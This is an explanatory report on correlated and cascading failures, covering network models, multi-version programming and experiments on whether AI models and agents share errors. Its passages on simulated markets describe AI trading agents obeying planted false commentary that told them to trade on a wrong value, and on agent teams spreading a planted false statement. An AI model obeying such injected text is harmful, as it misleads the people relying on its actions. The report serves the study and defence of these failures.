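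Watts found that large cascades became possible over a wider range of networks when thresholds varied more from node to node around the same mean. This is his most awkward result for advocates of diversity. Suppose every node has ten neighbours and a threshold of 0.18, so that a node switches only after two neighbours have switched, and a single switch does not spread. Now lower the threshold to 0.08 for a fifth of the nodes and raise it to 0.205 for the rest. The mean is still 0.18, but the first group is now vulnerable to a single switched neighbour, while the rest need three. Each vulnerable node that switches has nine other neighbours, of which 1.8 on average are vulnerable, so the change spreads among them. Many of the remaining nodes then have three switched neighbours and switch as well, and in a large random network the cascade eventually reaches almost every node. *A simple model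 of global cascades on random hypergraphs* (2024) finds the same effect of varied thresholds when influence passes through groups rather than pairs.

In Watts's model, varying the nodes' thresholds made large cascades easier to start, but varying their number of links made them harder to start. Nodes that are vulnerable because they have few neighbours also have few links through which to pass a change on, whereas a node with a low threshold can be both vulnerable and well connected.

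However, variety is dangerous only because it can create easily tipped nodes. Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal (2026), in *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades*, studied a family of threshold distributions in which a lower value of one parameter, α, puts more thresholds near zero. In well-connected networks, the average number of nodes tipped by each node that switches is proportional to z^(1−α), where z is the average number of links per node. If α is 0.5, quadrupling the links doubles this average; if α is 2, it cuts the average to a quarter. Adding links therefore makes cascades easier when many nodes are very easy to tip, and harder when few are. The result assumes random links, thresholds unrelated to a node's number of links, and a tiny initial shock. It covers only whether a large cascade is possible, not how likely or how large it would be.

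A developer who replaces one model with several of different quality could therefore make this kind of cascade more likely, even if the models' average resistance stays the same. Replacing the weakest models would help more than adding variety.

The effect of cutting links also depends on the kind of spreading. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) compares the conditions for two kinds in networks where nodes have similar numbers of links. With ten links per node, an ordinary infection can spread widely if its strength is above one in ten, while a threshold cascade can do so only if the threshold is below one in ten. Doubling the links changes both figures to one in twenty, which makes the infection easier to start and the threshold cascade harder.

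### Networks that depend on each other

A system can also fail because it loses something it needs. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of power stations that need computers to control them, and computers that need electricity from the power stations. In the paper's model, each node in network A is paired with one node in network B, and each depends on the other. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network.

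The cascade starts when some nodes in A fail at random. Their partners in B stop working, which cuts other B nodes off from B's main cluster. Those nodes also fail, as do their partners in A, which breaks up A further. This repeats until no more nodes fail.

A random network with an average of k links per node keeps a main cluster if more than 1/k of its nodes remain after the first failures. If two such networks depend on each other, more than about 2.46/k must remain. With four links per node, the single network can lose up to 75% of its nodes before it loses its main cluster, while the pair can lose only 39%.

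Interdependent networks also collapse more abruptly. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) explains that the main cluster of an isolated network shrinks gradually to nothing, while that of interdependent networks disappears suddenly. In the example with four links, about 31% of nodes still work just above the threshold and almost none just below it. An operator who saw a third of the system still running would have no reason to expect that another small loss could stop the rest.

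Hubs protect coupled networks much less than they protect single ones, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other. Buldyrev and colleagues found that, for the same average number of links per node, coupled networks were more vulnerable to random failure when the number of links varied more from node to node, whereas a single network becomes less vulnerable.

Diversity does not prevent this kind of cascade. Power stations and computers are very different, but they fail together because each depends on the other. The model's assumptions are strict, because every node depends on exactly one partner and has no substitute for it. A control computer with its own generator would keep running if its power station failed.

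### Overload

Links can relieve stress on a node as well as spread harm, so having as few as possible isn't always best. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, studied this with a model of overload in power grids. Units of load arrive at random nodes, and each node can hold only as many units as it has links. A full node topples and sends one unit to each neighbour, which may then topple too. A small share of the load disappears on the way, because otherwise the network would fill up.

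A unit that arrives at a node with k links has a 1/k chance of toppling it, and a toppled node sends out k units. Each toppling therefore causes one more on average, which is the threshold between cascades dying out and growing. At this threshold, most cascades are small, but a few are enormous.

In a simulation of two networks of 2,000 nodes, each node had three links within its own network and, with probability p, a link to the other network. As p rose from 0.001 to about 0.075, the chance that more than half of a network toppled fell by about 70%, because the neighbouring network absorbed some of the load. Above 0.075 the chance rose again, because more load came in from the neighbour and load that a network had sent away returned more easily.

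The best level of connection depends on which failures an operator wants to prevent and on whose behalf. An operator that wanted the fewest small cascades in its own network would have no outside links. In one pair of networks, the best level of connection, p, was about 0.05 for the network with three internal links per node and about 0.3 for the network with four, so no single level suited both. The largest cascades across the two networks together kept growing as p rose. *Sandpile cascades on interacting tree-like networks* (2010), an earlier version of the work, concluded that adding links reduces large cascades in one network, but that preventing cascades that are large in both requires removing links. Each operator could therefore make a sensible choice for its own network and leave society more exposed to failure across networks at the same time.

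Most of this increase came from extra capacity. A new link raises the capacity of the nodes at its ends, and in the model new load soon uses up the added capacity. When the researchers replaced internal links with external ones, which kept capacity constant, the largest combined cascades did not grow significantly.

### Small and large losses

*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) examines how lending links between banks affect losses. In its model, banks invest in projects and owe money to outside creditors, such as depositors, whom they must pay first. A bank whose project returns too little has to sell it early at a loss. If that doesn't raise enough, the bank defaults, and the banks that lent to it bear the shortfall in proportion to their loans. Those banks may then default too.

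When losses are small, the safest arrangement is for each bank to owe equal amounts to all the others, and the most fragile is a ring in which each bank owes everything to one other bank. When losses are large enough, dense links spread failure instead, and a system divided into groups with few claims on one another is much less fragile.

A simplified calculation with ten banks shows how this happens. Each bank can absorb a loss of 3 and passes any remainder to the banks that lent to it. One bank fails, and its lenders take a loss. The table shows how many of the other nine fail.

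| Loss to lenders | All ten linked | Ring | Two separate groups of five, fully linked inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 36 | 9 | 9 | 4 |

In the fully linked system, a loss of 18 costs each of the nine other banks 2, which they can absorb. A loss of 36 costs each of them 4, and they all fail. The separate groups do worse with the smaller loss, because only four banks share it, but they save five banks from the larger one. With separate groups, outside creditors also bear more of the larger loss, 24 instead of 9, because four banks can absorb only 12 of it while nine can absorb 27.

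*Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020), a survey of the field, calls this property "robust-yet-fragile", meaning that the same network can do well under one kind of shock and badly under another. A regulator who has observed only small shocks would have evidence in favour of dense links, but no evidence about how large a shock must be before those links become dangerous.

Even for small shocks, adding a few links to a sparse network may not reduce systemic risk. *The systemic impact of edges in financial networks* (2025) estimated how much each link between a bank and a firm added to systemic risk in one sparse network, for initial shocks of 5% to 100%. The great majority of the estimates were positive, meaning the link increased risk. In such a network, a new link opens a route for losses while there are still too few links to share them widely.

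### Different types, fewer links and spare capacity

Three remedies are easy to confuse: using different types of system, cutting links between systems (*modularity*), and keeping spare capacity. Each works against only some of the ways failure spreads.

| How failure spreads | Different types | Fewer links | Spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failed sender can be enough, as with a false record | Stops it if few failures pass between types | Stops it | No effect |
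| Systems follow a proportion of their neighbours | Can help or harm, depending on the weakest types | Can make it worse | No effect |
| Systems lose something they need | No effect unless another type can supply it | Stops it if systems need less from each other | Stops it if there is a backup supply |
| Load or losses move to other systems | No effect | Contains it, but leaves less help nearby | Stops it until the capacity is full |

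Using different types of system helps contain a failure that has to exploit a particular flaw at every step, but not one that spreads through extra load. If one AI provider goes down and its customers switch to a rival, the rival's servers can overload no matter how different its model is. When another type of system can take over the lost work, the benefit comes as much from its spare capacity as from its being a different type.

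Cutting links can stop a cascade even among identical systems. In the first branching example, reducing the number of receivers from four to one lowers the average number of further failures from 2 to 0.5. If there are no links between groups, a cascade can't spread beyond the group where it starts. But identical systems in separate groups can still fail together from a common cause. And in Watts's model with a threshold of 0.18, cutting from ten links to three moves the network from a safe level of connection to one where large cascades can start.

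Modularity also blocks useful information. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) estimates this loss for teams of AI agents arranged in layers, where each agent summarises the work of those below it. Based on records of agents at work, it calculates that a second layer keeps only about 54% of the findings a single agent would have kept. But the top agent reads far less material that could contain errors. With 100 findings and two layers, it would read ten summaries.

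Spare capacity absorbs load and losses, and it works best where links allow them to be shared. In the fully linked banking example, raising the amount each bank can absorb from 3 to 4 would prevent all nine further failures after a loss of 36. If the banks were in two separate groups, each bank would need to absorb 9 to prevent further failures. However, the capacity has to stay unused until the emergency, as Brummitt and colleagues show with simulations in which everyday load fills it. Spare capacity also doesn't protect against false information, so doubling a hospital's servers would not make it less likely to accept a false entry of "sepsis unlikely".

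## Experiments: whether different AI models make the same errors

Systems built separately by different people or companies still fail together more often than they would by chance. Researchers have found this in programs written by students, programs written by AI models, and AI models' answers to exam questions. Using different systems reduces joint failures, but by much less than it would if the systems failed independently. Researchers disagree about the reason, which affects what kind of diversity is worth adding.

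### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Engineers call the voting method that Eckhardt and Lee analysed *N-version programming*. By the mid-1980s, Airbus was using two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310 airliner. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently.

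Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification. Each program read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson drew a new set of tests for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a carefully tested reference program.

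Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. Yet on some inputs eight programs failed together. The average failure rate was 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently at that rate, the chance of even one such input among a million would have been less than one in a trillion. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. They had suspected that people working alone tend to make the same mistakes in the same difficult places, which is the mechanism behind Eckhardt and Lee's formula. When asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

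The result angered supporters of the method, above all Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several former students. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said that the students had worked casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also pointed to a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended. That study, which used 921,000 test inputs and included one of the critics as a participant, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently.

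In its own later experiment, UCLA reported that identical faults were rare, but it counted faults in the code, not the times programs failed together. Knight and Leveson had found that quite different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of two programs, could make both fail on the same input.

Critics also objected to how Knight and Leveson defined failure. If two programs out of three fail but give different wrong outputs, the voter can detect that there is no majority and refuse to answer. Knight and Leveson counted this as a system failure, but the critics did not. The right definition depends on whether stopping is safe. The A310 system could safely disconnect itself when its two programs disagreed because the crew had backup procedures, but an interceptor that stays on the ground during an attack has failed.

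Voting still helped, with the reply giving an average failure rate of 0.004% for groups of three, about one-seventeenth of the rate for single programs. Littlewood and colleagues put the improvement at tenfold. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 400-fold. An engineer who assumed independence would have improved the system but underestimated its failure rate by a factor of more than 20. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify the assumption for software that must almost never fail.

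### Programs that AI models write

AI has made it easy to produce many versions of a program. In a July 2026 review, Ghanem describes two experiments that tested whether such versions fail independently. Ghanem concludes that the failures were far from independent in both experiments, although diversity helped in both.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision. They used 23 models in five agent systems and asked each model for one version each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In the million-input trial, 27 of the 48 never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times.

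There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. This comparison understates the problem, because the worst program failed so often that most of the 115 expected joint failures involve it. The 17 Rust programs had 419 joint failures, compared with five expected under independence.

Most of these errors came from one mistake in geometry. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Models from different companies made this mistake in all three languages. In 87 pairs of programs from different agent systems, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

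Ron and colleagues then tested majority voting in all 17,296 possible groups of three. Average failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for the groups. The worst program accounts for more than half of the 387, and the other 47 averaged about 173. Voting therefore protected very well against one unusually bad program but much less against the common mistake.

About 68% of the three-program groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, and the worst had 419. A group's result depended almost entirely on whether two of its members had made the common mistake, because the vote gave hardly any protection if they had.

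Some other failures occurred because the specification did not make clear how to measure an angle. Ghanem argues that an ensemble of any size has this limitation, because it judges a program against a specification that it cannot check.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on a broader set of tasks, using 224 programming-contest problems, five languages and three styles of instruction. They left out problems that were too easy or too hard for most models, and discarded programs that failed basic checks. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. For example, if two programs each fail six of 30 tests, the overlap expected by chance is 6 × 6/30, or 1.2 tests on average.

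On average, the failures of 66% of program pairs overlapped significantly more than this on ordinary tests. The figure rose to 72% on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, which is discouraging for anyone who wants diversity as protection in unusual conditions.

A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the language helped a little, and asking for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. But the groups from a single model still had higher reliability, at 0.94, probably because the strongest models wrote more of the programs that survived the basic checks. A buyer who replaced a strong model with a mixture of weaker ones would benefit more from voting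 but could still end up with a worse system.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice tests can show both whether two models get the same question wrong and whether they choose the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used two public leaderboards, the first with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the second with 349 models and 12,032 questions. On the first, where each question had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong option at random. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

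The 60% figure measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. In those cases, a user who checked one model's answer against the other's would have no warning of the error, whereas a disagreement would at least show that something was wrong.

More accurate models agreed more in their errors. On the smaller leaderboard, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with 5.5 percentage points more agreement, compared with 2.2 points when both models came from the same company. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company and a basic architecture mattered more than accuracy. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, using a measure that corrects for accuracy and uses the probability each model assigns to every option. Ghanem notes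 that the paper also found that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves.

Factors other than similarity between the models could explain part of this agreement. Wrong options are rarely equally plausible, so even unrelated models would agree more than 33% of the time. Answer keys also contain errors. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to have made the same mistake. This would happen most often with accurate models, so faulty keys could also explain some of the link between accuracy and agreement.

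To see how such correlations could affect hiring, the researchers had 20 language models rank job applicants using real CVs. In their simulation, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms used the same model for the same job, 75% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When the firms used 20 different models, the figure was about 20%. If each firm had chosen independently at random, it would have been 0.3%. Using different models therefore prevented most of the exclusion, though some of the applicants who still got no interviews may have been unsuitable.

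### Questions that every model gets wrong

Pairwise results cannot show how often a whole group fails, so Chen counted the questions that every model missed. The largest test used 67 models from 21 providers, including several of the leading models of June 2026. Of the 330 mathematics problems that all of them attempted, 17 (5.2%) were missed by every model. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%.

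| Task | Models | Questions | Missed by every model | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% |
| Harder mathematics | 67 | 298 | 13 | 4.4% |
| Programming contests | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | Probably below 3% |
| Graduate science, written answers | 18 | 79 | 10 | 12.7% |

The science results depended heavily on the test's format. If 18 models each guess at random among four options, at least one will be right 99.4% of the time, so a multiple-choice test almost never records a failure of the whole group. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, joint failures appeared. The two runs did not use exactly the same models, but average accuracy among the 11 models in both fell from 66% to 51%. A panel of five AI models graded the written answers. The number of questions that every tested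 model missed ranged from three to 19, depending on how many panel members had to accept an answer for it to count as correct.

Chen predicted a joint failure rate of 2.1% from the models' individual error rates and pairwise correlations, assuming that one hidden factor, which follows a bell curve, makes each question easier or harder for all models. The observed rate of 5.2% was about 2.5 times higher, with a range of 1.7 to 3.4. A more detailed prediction that used each pair's correlation separately gave 2.3%. For two models, the predicted and observed rates matched, and the gap widened as Chen added models. The ratio can depend heavily on the statistical method. An earlier version of the analysis found a ratio of 32 because it used a type of correlation unsuited to right-or-wrong data.

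Mislabelled questions could explain part of the excess. If the official answer to a problem is wrong, nearly every model is marked wrong, including all those that solve it correctly. This can produce the kind of universal failure that pairwise correlations miss. The predicted 2.1% is about seven of the 330 problems, so at least ten of the 17, or about 3% of all the problems, would have to be mislabelled to remove the excess. The number would be somewhat higher because removing those problems would also lower the prediction.

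Chen describes no check of the answer key for the mathematics problems, so mislabelling remains a possible explanation. The comparison of multiple-choice and written answers does not rule it out, because a model may pick a wrongly keyed option by luck but is unlikely to write that answer unprompted. Mislabelling is less likely in the programming test, where Chen kept only problems for which a known correct solution passed the grader. All the models still failed the same five of 63 problems, about three times the number predicted (range 1.5 to 6.2). Mislabelling therefore cannot easily explain the whole pattern, although this evidence rests on only five problems.

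A simple check would be to compare the models' answers to the 17 mathematics problems. If the strongest models all gave the same answer to a problem, someone should recheck the key. If their answers were scattered, the problem was probably too hard.

### A hidden flaw or a hard question

Models can fail together because they share a defect or because the question is hard. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, tried to separate these explanations using records of 395 models on 27,842 questions. The study's agreement score is 0 when two models' failures overlap no more than chance would predict, given their failure rates. The median pair scored 0.498, which looks like strong evidence of monoculture.

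Zinner then removed the effect of difficulty with a standard formula from exam statistics:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of being right. Once the formula had accounted for ability and difficulty, the median correlation between the remaining errors of pairs of models was −0.018, which is practically zero.

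This weakens the claim that the models share a hidden flaw. Two models that had inherited a defect from a common source should fail together more often than the difficulty of the questions predicts, but the typical pair did not. High raw agreement is therefore poor evidence of such a defect, because hard questions would produce it even among unrelated models.

But joint failures are no rarer after the adjustment. The two sepsis models in the earlier example both struggled with patients without fever. An analyst who adjusted for fever would find no remaining correlation between their errors, but the hospital would still have to treat those patients, and both models would still miss many of them. Someone deciding whether to rely on several models therefore needs the unadjusted rate of joint failure, while the adjusted correlation helps explain why the models fail.

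Difficulty is also harder to separate from a common flaw than the formula suggests, because analysts usually estimate a question's difficulty from the same answers they want to explain. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard. For example, patients without fever are "hard" for models that rely on temperature, but a blood test might identify them easily. The usual way of fitting the formula also sets each question's difficulty so that unexpected successes and failures on it roughly cancel, which pushes the average remaining correlation towards zero. An independent measure of difficulty, such as how well human experts do on the same questions, would help to distinguish difficulty from a common flaw.

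Zinner also tested ten models on 1,500 new questions. Even after the adjustment, models from different families had a small positive correlation of 0.068, with a range of 0.039 to 0.093. Models that failed together did not group by company. On a scale where 0 is a chance match and 1 is a perfect one, the match between these groups and the companies was 0.012 in the old records and −0.071 in the new test. In the old records, only about 4% of possible pairs of models had enough questions in common to compare, and the company comparison covered 127 models from six families.

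The results of Chen and Zinner are compatible. Chen's prediction already includes a factor that acts like difficulty, so the excess of 2.5 times is measured against a bell curve of difficulty rather than against independence. The extra questions that every model gets wrong could be very hard, expose a flaw in all current models, or have a wrong answer key.

Under either of the first two possibilities, another language model is unlikely to help as a backup on such questions, whichever company sells it, but a method with different weaknesses might. Ghanem recommends software tools that check programs by fixed rules, because they do not learn from the same text as the models. Each tool covers only some kinds of error, so one that detects memory errors will miss a flaw that lets the wrong person open a file.

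### Choosing models for their differences

Adding models without regard to quality can make answers worse. Chen tested every group of three from 15 models and compared each group's majority vote with its best model. On average, the vote was about two percentage points less accurate on an easy set of questions and ten points less on a hard one, because weaker models outvoted the strongest. When Chen used models of similar accuracy, a vote among three different models beat a vote among three separate answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points.

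A buyer who wants models that make different errors needs a way to identify them before they fail. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) proposes measuring how differently models construct their text. Tieman and Markou collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the answers with ordinary file-compression software. If two answers have patterns in common, compressing them together saves more space than compressing them separately. To remove the effect of length and of how often each character appears, they repeated the comparison with the contents of each answer shuffled. Their measure of diversity was the part of the original result that the shuffled version could not predict.

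They then gave the models ten unrelated sets of test questions. On all ten, pairs that scored as more different gave the same wrong answer less often, after adjustment for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. The calculation also allowed for tempting wrong options, because it compared how often each pair gave the same wrong answer with how often the other models chose that answer. The effect was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22. Differences in meaning alone did not clearly predict fewer shared errors.

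Tieman and Markou also ranked all 501,942 possible groups of five models by diversity and compared the 200 most diverse with other groups of similar accuracy. A group gave an answer only if at least three members agreed on it. The diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 given by the others. Of the 1.3 wrong answers avoided, roughly 0.8 were replaced by correct answers and 0.4 by no answer, because the group reached no majority.

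The reduction in wrong answers is well supported, with a range of 0.35 to 2.17 fewer per 100 questions. The evidence on the worst outcome is weaker. Compared with the comparison groups, the diverse groups had only 0.39 fewer questions per 100 on which all five members were wrong. When all five were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer somewhat less often than the comparison groups did, but the range for that difference included zero. The results also depended on the compression software and were weaker with two common programs.

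So careful selection can make a group of current models somewhat more reliable without reducing accuracy, but their failures remain far from independent. Tieman and Markou think this is partly because today's models differ so little. They suspect the models are alike because they were trained on similar data, and perhaps on one another's outputs.

### What tests of answers leave out

All of these tests present fixed inputs and score each response separately. An AI agent that controls a payment system or a power grid takes a series of actions, and each action changes the situation it faces next. Tieman and Markou leave such agents to future work. They warn that shared biases could grow stronger when a model's output is fed back into it or into another model. A question-and-answer test cannot detect this, because a wrong answer to one question does not affect the next.

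The experiments also do not measure the timing of failures. A joint failure rate of 5.2% on a set of mathematics problems does not show whether real systems would meet the problems they all fail on at scattered times or all on the same day. A new kind of fraud or an unusual disease could confront every system at once, and the joint failure rate that week might be far higher than in any test, even though the models had not changed.

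Systems in use may also receive the same false information or conflicting instructions. When Zinner gave models instructions that severely conflicted in meaning, joint failures rose to 4.3 times their normal level (range 3.4 to 5.9). Giving them all the same misleading evidence had a modest effect in an older group of models and no clear effect in a newer one. Neither result shows how often such conditions arise outside a laboratory. But benchmark questions normally contain no false evidence or conflicting instructions, so ordinary scores are a poor measure of this danger.

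Tests can also exaggerate the danger. A coding agent may be able to run its program, notice an error and correct it, and a bank can hold a suspicious payment until someone has checked it. An error that a person can reverse within an hour may do little harm even if every model makes it. But an exam with an answer key would miss the harm that agreement can do when models act instead of answering. When the trading agents in the study by Ross and colleagues all buy or sell together, they can do harm even if no single decision is obviously wrong.

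## Experiments: how errors spread among AI agents

AI agents can affect one another through something they all act on, such as a market price, or through messages. Researchers have tested both routes, mostly in groups where every agent runs the same model. In a simulated market, agreement among the agents improved prices when their information was correct and made prices much worse when it was false. The few experiments that combined different models gave conflicting results, which depended partly on what the agents exchanged.

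### Models that trade alike

Ross and colleagues, who calculated the variance floor for trading agents, also tested which of their seven models trade alike. Their 64 scenarios varied the gap between price and true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. Each model answered every scenario five times, and they averaged the answers. For each of the 21 pairs of models, they measured how closely the trades matched, leaving out the response to the price gap.

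More capable pairs matched more closely, whether the researchers measured capability with an exam in knowledge and reasoning or with a public ranking based on users' votes. With either measure, chance alone would produce a link this strong at most about once in 1,000 trials. Having the same provider made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that buying models from more companies does not address the main cause of correlated behaviour.

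The evidence about companies is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The study's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, and any seven of them would form only three same-company pairs. With so few, even a large effect could go undetected. The 21 pairs are also not independent, because each model appears in six of them.

The link with capability is better supported, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found a similar link across far more models. But noise could explain some of it. If a weak model's answers vary more at random, they will match other models' answers less closely, even if the models share the same underlying habits. Some of the agreement may also have been sensible rather than mistaken, because what remained after the researchers removed the response to the price gap still included reactions to trends and analysts' views.

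### The same market with true and false information

Ross and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of trading in a single asset to see how such agreement affects prices. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two-thirds. The AI agents saw the current price, recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value. The other traders bought and sold at random. The price rose with net buying and fell with net selling.

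The researchers tested two Claude models and one Gemini model, each in its own market, with five runs at each proportion of AI traders. The average gap between price and true value shrank as AI agents replaced random traders. When all the traders were AI agents, the gap was 1.3 for the Gemini model, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Gemini model traded most strongly on the gap and corrected it best. Sonnet, the most capable of the three on both general measures, traded most cautiously and left the largest gap.

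In a second experiment, every agent also received eight pieces of market commentary each round. In one version, the comments were generic and pointed in different directions. All three models still kept prices closer to the true value than random traders did, and all their orders moved the price the right way. In the other version, all eight comments said that the estimate of true value was 25–30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. The pricing error rose with the share of AI traders, until it was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders alone. The share of orders that moved the price the right way fell to 68% for the Gemini model, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

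Random traders did better because their mistakes partly cancelled. The AI agents all read the same false claim and sold together, so each additional agent pushed the price further from the true value. The experiment was severe, however. The comments contained an instruction, so the results partly measure how readily the models obey text they are shown. The market also had no informed trader who could ignore the comments and profit by buying the underpriced asset. The size of the error is therefore weak evidence about real markets, but the reversal shows that testing agents with accurate information can poorly predict how they behave when the information is false.

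### What mixing models might have changed

Each simulated market contained only one family of models, so the study did not test whether a mixed population would have done better. Ross and colleagues address the question only in theory. They divide the part of an agent's trades that the price gap does not explain into three components: one common to its model family, one common to all agents, and one of its own. In a very large market with F equally common families,

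Variance that remains = variance common to all agents + (variance common to a family) / F

Suppose the component common to all agents accounts for 30% of a single agent's variance, the family component for 40% and the agent's own component for 30%. A market with one family would keep 70% of the variance, one with four families would keep 40%, and adding more families could never bring it below 30%.

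In the simulation, the agents' trades were correlated mainly because all the agents started with the same cash and holdings. They reached their limits at about the same time and then traded alike. Giving them different starting positions would reduce this source of correlation, even if they all ran the same model.

The researchers expect mixing model families to give no protection against false news, because the news adds to the component common to all agents. That assumes every family reacts to the news in the same way, but the share of correct orders ranged from 42% to 68% across the three models they tested. A mixed market might therefore do better than the worst uniform one, though it would probably not match the 100% that all three models achieved with neutral comments.

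### Errors at the hub and at the edge

When agents work in teams and exchange messages, the damage from an error depends on where it starts. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built teams of three or four agents with six widely used software frameworks. They gave one agent a false statement and counted an agent as affected if its output relied on the statement, but not if it rejected it. In five of the six frameworks the error eventually reached every agent, and in the sixth it reached 89% on average. Including a reviewer did not reliably stop the error from spreading.

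Two of the frameworks used a supervisor, or hub, that passed work to the other agents and collected the results. An error that started with the supervisor reached the whole team in both frameworks, while one that started with a worker at the edge reached 9.7% of the team in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

Xie and colleagues take this as evidence that the supervisor can block workers' errors, but the supervisor also chose which worker to activate, and it may not have activated the one with the false statement. One agent in a team of four is 25%, so if 9.7% is the average share of agents affected, then in most runs even that worker did not use the statement. The result shows that errors at the hub are more dangerous in these teams, but it does not measure how well a supervisor catches a worker's mistake.

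The researchers also report that correcting errors late is worse than correcting them early. A correction at the second step came after one round of contaminated work, and a correction at the sixth came after 3.9 rounds. Contaminated work would pile up over time even if late corrections were just as effective as early ones, so these figures measure how much work has to be redone, not whether the agents become harder to persuade.

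Position also matters in much larger simulated populations. In Passaro and colleagues' simulations, overturning a convention took a median of 35% of the agents when they held the least connected positions, compared with 3% when they held the hubs.

### Twenty-five agents, together and alone

Messages can also make agents more alike when nobody has planted an error. Measuring this requires knowing how much the agents would have changed without contact, so Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, ran each group of 25 agents twice, once with messages and once with each agent seeing only its own earlier replies.

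The agents discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration and the direction of national politics for ten rounds. Each had a role, such as nurse or accountant, and a starting opinion, with equal numbers on each side. All the agents in a group ran the same model, one of three small open models, so the study did not test groups that mixed models. A separate model scored every reply from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). The researchers measured diversity as the variance of these scores.

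| Who reads whom | Variance in round 1 | Variance in round 10 | Loss without contact | Further loss from contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.573 | 0.324 | 0.249 | – |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.573 | 0.075 | 0.249 | 0.249 |
| About six neighbours, with a few long-distance links | 0.573 | 0.165 | 0.249 | 0.159 |
| Six or seven neighbours, mostly in the same half of the group | 0.573 | 0.097 | 0.249 | 0.227 |

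When all the agents read one another, half of the loss would have happened without any contact. Without the solo runs, the discussion would have appeared to cause all of it. Almost all of the solo loss occurred between the first and second rounds, and some of it may come from the experiment's instructions, because only the first round's instructions told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned opinion.

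Contact brought the agents' opinions closer together and also made them more extreme. In 53 of the 108 group runs, every agent that still held an opinion ended on the same side. The agents' average distance from neutral rose from 0.70 to 0.78, whereas these balanced groups would have moved towards neutral if the agents had averaged their views. Among agents working alone, the distance fell to 0.60. Anyone who treated the final vote as 25 separate judgements would often have seen unanimity on a question with no correct answer.

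Fadel and colleagues also tried to slow the loss of variance in opinions by changing the instructions. Their most effective method hid the agents' names, merged near-identical arguments, had agents face a devil's advocate, and let an agent change its position only if the change did not depend on the order in which it read the arguments. This doubled the average variance left in round 10, from 0.113 to 0.226, but opinions still lost at least half of their original variance in 91 of 108 runs. On average, the method delayed the loss of half the variance by about one round.

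### Mixed teams that share their solutions

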